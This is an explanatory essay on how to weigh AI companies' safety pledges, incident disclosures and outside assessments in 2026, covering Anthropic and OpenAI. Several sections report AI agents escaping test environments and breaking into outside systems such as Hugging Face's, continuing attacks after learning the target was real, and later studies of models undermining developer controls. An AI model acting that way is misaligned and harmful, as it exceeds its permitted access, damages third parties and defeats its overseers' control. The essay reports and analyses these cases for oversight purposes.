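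The Future of Life Institute judges AI companies partly by its own policy views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. In October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did.

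The institute's advocacy matters a good deal for the grades, because the graders chose how much weight to give each indicator. It matters much less for the finding about pauses, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. Apart from any bias, the index is limited because its compilers could not verify what companies said about themselves and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

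Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, because the businesses that use those models can add their own safety controls. It also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework, which a company can write whether or not it releases its weights.

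The larger companies had made a different kind of statement shortly before the index came out. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause under these statements would happen only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause. An outsider can't mark such a pledge as broken, since its conditions may never arise.

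### What Anthropic's third policy changed

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented, because both versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy are public. Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, went through the third version in detail. These are its main differences from the second:

- The promise to pause is gone, and no fixed rule now stops Anthropic from releasing a model past a danger threshold. Anthropic will hold back if it has a significant lead, and it aims to match competitors that have strong protections. If a close competitor has weak ones, the policy promises nothing definite.
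- Numbered safety levels with fixed requirements gave way to a duty to make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons and hacking dropped off the list of dangers that the policy covers. Sabotage by Anthropic's own models joined it.
- Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and keep a public roadmap of safety goals.
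- If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk others are already creating, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the risk report.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead without strong protections. This argument is coherent and may be correct, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, and much of the promise's value lay in binding the company in that situation. The second version was also less absolute than its reputation suggests, since it let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

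This promise should be marked "changed" and counted among those that require a sacrifice to keep. Around the same time, Anthropic was using its staff survey to argue that its newest model fell short of a threshold for automating research, so the old policy may have been close to requiring a sacrifice. In its favour, Anthropic made the change openly.

Mowshowitz wrote of the new version, "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Even so, the roadmap adds some rows to the spreadsheet. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets its goal of producing a plan for policymakers by 1 July 2026. Its goal of "world-class" internal red-teaming by 1 January 2027 will be harder to check, because the roadmap leaves Anthropic to judge what is world-class.

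### Incidents as evidence

A company chooses when to make a promise but not when something goes wrong, so its behaviour after an incident is harder to stage. Useful questions include who found the problem, how long the company took to disclose it, and whether its first explanation proved accurate.

Anthropic discovered its three break-ins after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its own records. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began its search two days later, found the three cases on 24 July, started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Six days from discovery to publication is fast, but the earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

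Anthropic's first account was incomplete. It had searched about 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, it noticed runs that the search had missed, including a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much wider search that followed. Software picked out 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The search found no other cases as serious.

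Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, already acknowledged two alignment problems. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It now thinks the models were biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that they recklessly pursued their task. It regretted making strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

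The September assessment also weakened a reassurance Anthropic had given in July, that its most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers restarted the same run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the restarts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

These corrections show that Anthropic's early explanations lean in its favour, so a reader should wait a month or two before relying on one. They also show that the company looks for evidence against its own account and publishes what it finds. The most useful next evidence will come from METR, whose agreement for an independent investigation runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the investigators.

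It is less clear who first noticed OpenAI's incident. Anthropic listed its own proactive search as a difference between the two cases, which implies that OpenAI's was discovered another way, although Anthropic had an interest in making the comparison. OpenAI disclosed the attack the same month it happened. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, although people had previously thought there were only one or two.

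OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside reviews. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, set out the report's main findings and what the company had still not disclosed. OpenAI had also been updating its online account of the incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such updates are not a failure in themselves, because dated corrections preserve what a company knew at each stage, but that changing the account silently would be one. This seems a fair rule for Anthropic as well.

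OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It described this second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's most advanced training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

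Outsiders know about the September lapse mainly through OpenAI, so they have less to check its account against than they did after the Hugging Face attack. The lapse was the company's second known containment failure in about two months, which counts against its competence. But OpenAI stopped training its best models for eleven days, which must have been expensive, and no law or published pledge seems to have required it.

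Anthropic also stopped work without having promised to. After the July incidents, it suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In April, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them during that time.

Both companies paused in the same year that, according to the index, they weakened their pledges to pause. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop for days or weeks to fix a fault it has already found. The abandoned pledges concerned stopping for as long as necessary while competitors caught up, with no accident to point to. That is much harder, and nobody has yet seen a developer do it.

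Which incidents are known also depends on who has looked for them. A company that searches 481 million records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation. Until they do, a developer with no published incidents should have to show that it looked for them.

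### What insiders can add

Most of these accounts came from the companies or from investigators they had let in. Employees see more, but they can face heavy penalties for talking about it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

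Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms and his signature. A chief executive may well sign papers without reading them closely, but the first account had again left out something important. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

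Until then, the lack of public criticism from former staff gave outsiders very little reason for trust, because speaking up could have cost those staff a fortune. Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses the company of hiding non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backing down only after the criticism of OpenAI. One of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged in July 2024 that some agreements had contained such clauses and said the company was removing them. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which the institute thinks undermines Meta's reasonable written whistleblowing policy.

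In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism of risks, support open criticism, and let staff contact the board, regulators and independent experts anonymously. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Boeing's staff had been in a similar position, since much of what the company withheld from the FAA broke no rule.

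California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities. An engineer on another team, a contractor, or somebody who talks to a journalist gets much less protection. The European Union was due to extend its whistleblower protections to breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would create federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

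Insiders can be wrong, and grievances or new employers may bias some of them. Their accounts deserve the most weight when they describe what they saw themselves, supply documents, and lose something by speaking. Kokotajlo's refusal met the last condition unusually well, but it is better evidence about OpenAI's contracts than about the dangers of its models.

### Two readings of Anthropic's record

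In October 2026, two informed people drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts about a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The news site Politico published the draft on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and arguably a step back from existing law on stopping the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft, saying that it put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. His defence appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*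 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company then agreed to change the draft.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, responded with nine criticisms of Anthropic's conduct. Encode's founder was a grader for the Future of Life Institute's index, so Encode and the index are not wholly independent sources. Dario Amodei replied publicly and at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the criticisms and summarises the reply.

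| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips, has deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and has Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and predates his call for the industry to slow down together | Little, since neither man disputes the facts. They differ on whether a safety-minded company should do these things |
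| The third scaling policy dropped the promise to slow or stop alone | The company needs flexibility | The text settles that the promise has gone. Later decisions will show how Anthropic uses the flexibility |
| A separate, weaker "compliance framework" has no binding rules on models used only inside the company | The company needs flexibility | Reading the framework |
| Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration best explained the break-ins, and later retracted this | Anthropic could have handled it better | Anthropic's September assessment mostly settles it, and METR's investigation may add more |
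| Anthropic remarked, after a White House accord on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better | Nothing much. It is a remark, though a revealing one |
| The draft bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled it better | The text of the revised bill |

Amodei disputed less of Calvin's list than one might expect. He mainly argued that Anthropic had helped safety in other ways over the past year, at great sacrifice, and that these far outweigh the list. He cited its support for SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the US Department of Defense.

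Claims that Anthropic acted against its own commercial interest are the right sort of evidence, though some are easier to confirm than others. The strongest evidence is its dispute with the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute, a critic of the company's military work, reports that Anthropic refused a demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. Legislators and their staff could confirm or deny Amodei's claim that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

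The delay to Mythos is harder to assess. Mowshowitz thinks that in several of these cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, left Anthropic little choice. Internal records from the time would show whether safety was the deciding reason. Anthropic has also filed a prospectus, and a figure there for sales lost to the China policy or the biological filters would be more credible than the same figure in an online post because it would carry more legal risk.

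Both lists are selective, like the set of industrial disasters that provided the warning signs. Each man picked the items that supported his case, so neither list shows how often Anthropic behaves well when doing so is expensive. A full list of its dated promises, including the dull ones, would be a better starting point. It would also separate broken promises from choices Calvin dislikes. For example, the change to the scaling policy removed a promise, but designing chips breaks none on his list.

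The deepest disagreement is about what Amodei calls the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by building powerful AI responsibly, and that this works far better if it is at the frontier. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but there is some evidence about whether companies copy each other. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, and the other leading developers later adopted their own frameworks, which fits Amodei's account. The same companies then loosened their pledges to pause, and OpenAI had made its requirements depend on its rivals' behaviour ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. So the influence seems to run in both directions.

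The new policy could soon provide a better test. It commits Anthropic to holding back if the company has a significant lead, and Anthropic's models were among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, so the first thing to watch for is whether it ever says so.

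## Reading an outside assessment

Whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals depends partly on models it hasn't released, so nobody can settle the question by comparing products. An outside assessor who can read the company's records might be able to. But readers of the assessor's report have to ask how much the company let the assessor see, and how much of that it let the assessor publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave assessors considerably more access but kept the right to remove material from the results.

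### Seven questions to ask

Assessors usually answer these questions in a methods section, an appendix or a note on redactions.

1. What did the assessor examine? It may have been one version of a model, a finished product with all its filters, or the way a company makes decisions.
2. What could the assessor see? Some only use the public product, while others read internal records, run unreleased models and interview staff.
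3. What did it take on trust? Look for facts that came only from the company.
4. Who chose the scope? An assessor who can follow up a surprise will find more than one who has to work through a fixed list.
5. Who could cut, delay or veto the text?
6. How old is the evidence? The date when the assessor gathered it matters more than the date of publication.
7. What would make the finding lapse? A new model might, or a change to the safeguards.

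The timing of an assessment affects what the assessor could examine, as well as how old the evidence is. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but the attack is good evidence for the argument.

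The facts an assessor took on trust can be hard to find, because people rarely list their assumptions. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's verdict would depend on. A company can excuse an omission by saying that nobody asked, but a false answer on a checklist is much harder to excuse. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

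A redaction removes evidence from an assessment but usually leaves the conclusion. A delay lets the conclusion go out of date. A veto can remove the whole report, and readers may never learn that it existed, so a favourable report that a company could have blocked is weaker evidence than one it couldn't have blocked. In METR's early 2026 exercise with four companies, METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information could appear in the public report.

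If a report doesn't answer one of the seven questions, it is sensible to assume the less favourable answer until someone supplies a better one. The missing answer is a reason to rely on the report less, but not to accuse anybody of hiding something.

### The four assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. Depending on the level, auditors would have access to training processes, the inside of models, records of how the company divides up its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff.

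- AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. It can catch a system that fails the auditor's own tests. It cannot rule out a problem elsewhere in the company, or one that the company left out of the files.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to accept the company's statements. The auditor also considers risks across the whole company, including those from models that only its own staff use. This should expose many honest mistakes and gaps between policy and practice, but a company determined to deceive could probably still manage it.
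- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. The auditor takes few assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, which leaves much less room for deception.
- AAL-4 is the only level at which an auditor can rule out deception serious enough to affect the result. It requires continuous checking, because a company could behave well for the length of a visit.

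Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice in AI. They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI and wanted the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the company's records were complete and that the model under test was the one the company really used. Sealed hardware could prove which model was in use, but it doesn't yet work for the largest models. Auditors would also need to analyse information too sensitive for a company to hand over, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might summarise it for them. They want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on these problems, and the leading companies to start pilots.

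The levels are one of eight design principles in the paper. Audits should also cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They should examine the company as a whole, give auditors deep access without exposing the company's secrets, and be kept up to date, so that a finding expires when its assumptions stop holding. The other principles are that auditors should be independent experts, use rigorous methods and explain their results clearly.

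The paper accepts that the public may get a summary or redacted version while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report. An assurance level therefore describes how confident the auditor can be, not how much of the auditor's reasoning readers can check. The two differed in METR's work at Anthropic.

### How METR's access to Anthropic changed

In the October 2025 pilot review, METR checked Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, a critique by its own staff, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. METR followed up with written questions and interviews, asking among other things whether any employee had blown the whistle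 about the report. METR also drew on its own earlier measurements of the models' abilities, but it mostly examined evidence that Anthropic had chosen or agreed to provide.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the cuts small and reasonable. Anthropic added some information to the public version at METR's suggestion.

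Both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but a reader who sees only the final version learns less about how careful the company was at the start.

METR still worked mainly from company materials in the first half of 2026. For the March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again had an unredacted copy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models carried very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey that Anthropic cited provided little information about the level of risk, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed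 with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported it. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but it would have given readers too much confidence in Anthropic's reasoning.

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. So a report can have no redactions and still leave out much of its evidence.

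On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish, though according to EconoTimes it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. This is an improvement, since Anthropic had held a veto over the review of misalignment risk that METR published five days after the announcement. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

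Anthropic wants evaluators to see the safety information that it cannot publish and to share their evidence and conclusions. How useful this is to the public depends on how much of the evidence is left after redaction, and METR's next assessment was discouraging on this point.

### The November assessment of AI research at Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If that makes research much faster, a company's abilities could grow faster than outsiders can check them. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far this had gone at Anthropic.

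Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on its assessment of Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, which is about half a year of one person's time. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

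Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores from Anthropic for those.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. A rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

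Readers never saw much of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration. That analysis would have been among the most useful parts for anyone trying to work out what happens next.

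#### What a reader can still learn

METR was able to publish its statistical analysis, which combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks into one index. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

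The public evidence therefore supports a speed-up of uncertain size. The figure of "about twice as fast" depends on METR's judgment of material that it could not show. Mowshowitz suspects that this hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it.

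The assessment also includes the dates when most of Anthropic's staff got access to unreleased models. Without these dates, an outsider would see only released models and could easily conclude that progress had not sped up much.

The most valuable finding came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

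The public wording sounded more certain than the private wording, though it wasn't false, and only an assessor who had read both could have shown the difference. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. To its credit, Anthropic apparently didn't use its right to redact the private wording.

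#### The reason for the redactions and their cost

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research.

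Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing instructions for speeding it up could add to that danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular cut served. In 2025 METR judged the company's redactions reasonable on balance. This time, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

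METR reduced the damage from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also had the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. With this information, readers can give less weight to a finding that rests on hidden evidence, instead of treating the published evidence as the whole case.

METR could see much more of Anthropic in November 2026 than a year earlier, but the public could see less of METR's reasoning. Giving the full report to someone with the power to act on it would help without informing rivals. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see it and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

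### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the shared rules. Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Scope and other terms vary by assessor.

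| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone could tell | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
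| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment under discussion | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | Under the shared rules |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, without results on internal-only models |

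Goodfire's work seems the least like an audit, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check on the company.

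OpenAI influenced the scope of all four. Two months earlier, it had published the areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which is about as much as an assessor can do when the company controls access.

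OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. People who will handle secrets need some screening, but it would also let a company turn away a critic.

#### What the assessors can publish

Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff can use. Apollo's argument about final versions suggests that those models may matter most, since a dangerous one could do harm inside the company long before release. A clean public report from Transluce will therefore cover only the released models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly if it disagrees with the company about access or redactions. The committee will be able to act on the full findings, but outsiders won't see them.

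Apollo's rules on redaction are more specific than most. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

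A more unusual restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The restriction is reasonable in that an employee can be mistaken or pass on a rumour. But it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from insiders, who are often the only people to know about a problem. Boeing's staff, for example, knew about the simulator result that, as far as Congress could find, nobody passed on to the FAA.

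The rule on delay follows a custom in software security, where researchers who find a flaw usually give the maker time to fix it, often 90 days. Delay makes sense for a finding that would help an attacker, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI's tests are badly designed, which helps no attacker and may be out of date in 90 days. Readers of these reports should check when the assessor finished its work.

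#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

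The critics are right on the narrow question of the promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between AI companies and the government, without mentioning Altman's pledge. On the scale used for scoring promises, the programme looks like a change to something weaker than the pledge, unless the pilot turns out to be a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

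The programme falls short of the pledge but still has value. OpenAI seems to have let these groups in without being legally required to, and Transluce will see material that outside evaluators generally have not seen. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is difficult. METR's six staff at Anthropic appear to have broader access than any of OpenAI's assessors, but Anthropic has used its redaction right heavily, and OpenAI's assessors have not yet published anything under the new terms.

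### How an accurate assessment can mislead

Even a sound assessment can leave people with a false impression, often because readers or the company's publicists stretch a narrow finding. In its 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. The report under review did not cover whether the model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it produced politically biased answers. Summarising the review as "METR found Claude safe" would claim far more than METR did. Readers can guard against this by completing the sentence "The assessor found no problem with..." as narrowly as the methods section allows.

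Findings also go out of date. METR's statement that risk was low applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but METR published it 16 weeks later, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report came close to this by defining which later models its argument would cover. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.1 was one of them, but METR relied partly on redacted information, so an outsider could not have applied that definition independently.

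The hardest problem to notice is several assessments resting on the same company document. In its March and May 2026 reviews, METR examined Anthropic's use of a staff survey, apparently the same one both times, and thought it weak evidence. If two assessors had relied on the survey instead, the public would have heard two favourable opinions based on the answers of the same 16 people.

In the invented example about safeguards, a neutral checker's word raised the chance that a safeguard works from 70% to about 95%. If an equally good second checker runs its own tests and also vouches for the safeguard, the chance rises to about 99.5%. But if both checkers read the same company log, and a misleading log would fool them both, the second opinion adds nothing and the chance stays at about 95%. Real cases fall somewhere in between. A reader can roughly judge how independent the assessments are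 by comparing the evidence each assessor lists, and can count an assessment as separate only to the extent that the assessor collected its own evidence.

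## Judging the regulators and government institutes

An assessor who finds a serious danger can warn the company and, if the contract allows, the public, but only governments have the legal power to stop a release. The harm from misplaced trust in a company therefore depends partly on whether a public body can learn about the problem and act in time. Public bodies need judging too, because they can fail even when they have enough power, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX.

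### Six tests for an overseer

1. Legal power. Ask what happens if the company says no. Some bodies can demand documents and test a model regardless, while others have to wait for an invitation. The power to stop a release is rarer.
2. Money and skill. Find out who sets the budget, whether a company could get it cut, and whether the staff understand the technology.
3. Rules on changing sides. Officials should have to wait before joining a company they supervised, and recruits from a company should stay out of decisions about it.
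4. Unwelcome findings. Look for a publication that a large domestic company, or the overseer's own minister, would have preferred not to see.
5. Penalties. What the overseer has actually imposed matters more than the maximum in the statute. A record of no fines can mean that companies behave well or that nobody is looking.
6. Candour about its own mistakes. Check who found them, how soon the overseer disclosed them, and whether anyone outside examined the account.

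Whether an institute can compel companies to submit models for testing or needs their consent matters more than it may seem. Suppose an institute catches 80% of the serious problems in the models it tests, but companies withhold half of the models that have such problems. The institute then catches only 40% of the problems, and even perfect testers would catch only 50%.

One advantage of relying on consent is that people tend to speak more freely to somebody who can't punish them. NASA's scheme for reporting near-misses depends on this, but it works alongside the FAA, which can ground an airline.

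### Regulatory capture and its channels

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as policy going against the public interest because of industry's influence on policymakers. A bad rule that officials came up with on their own is not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies lobbied for. Some industry influence is unavoidable and even useful, because officials need information that companies have.

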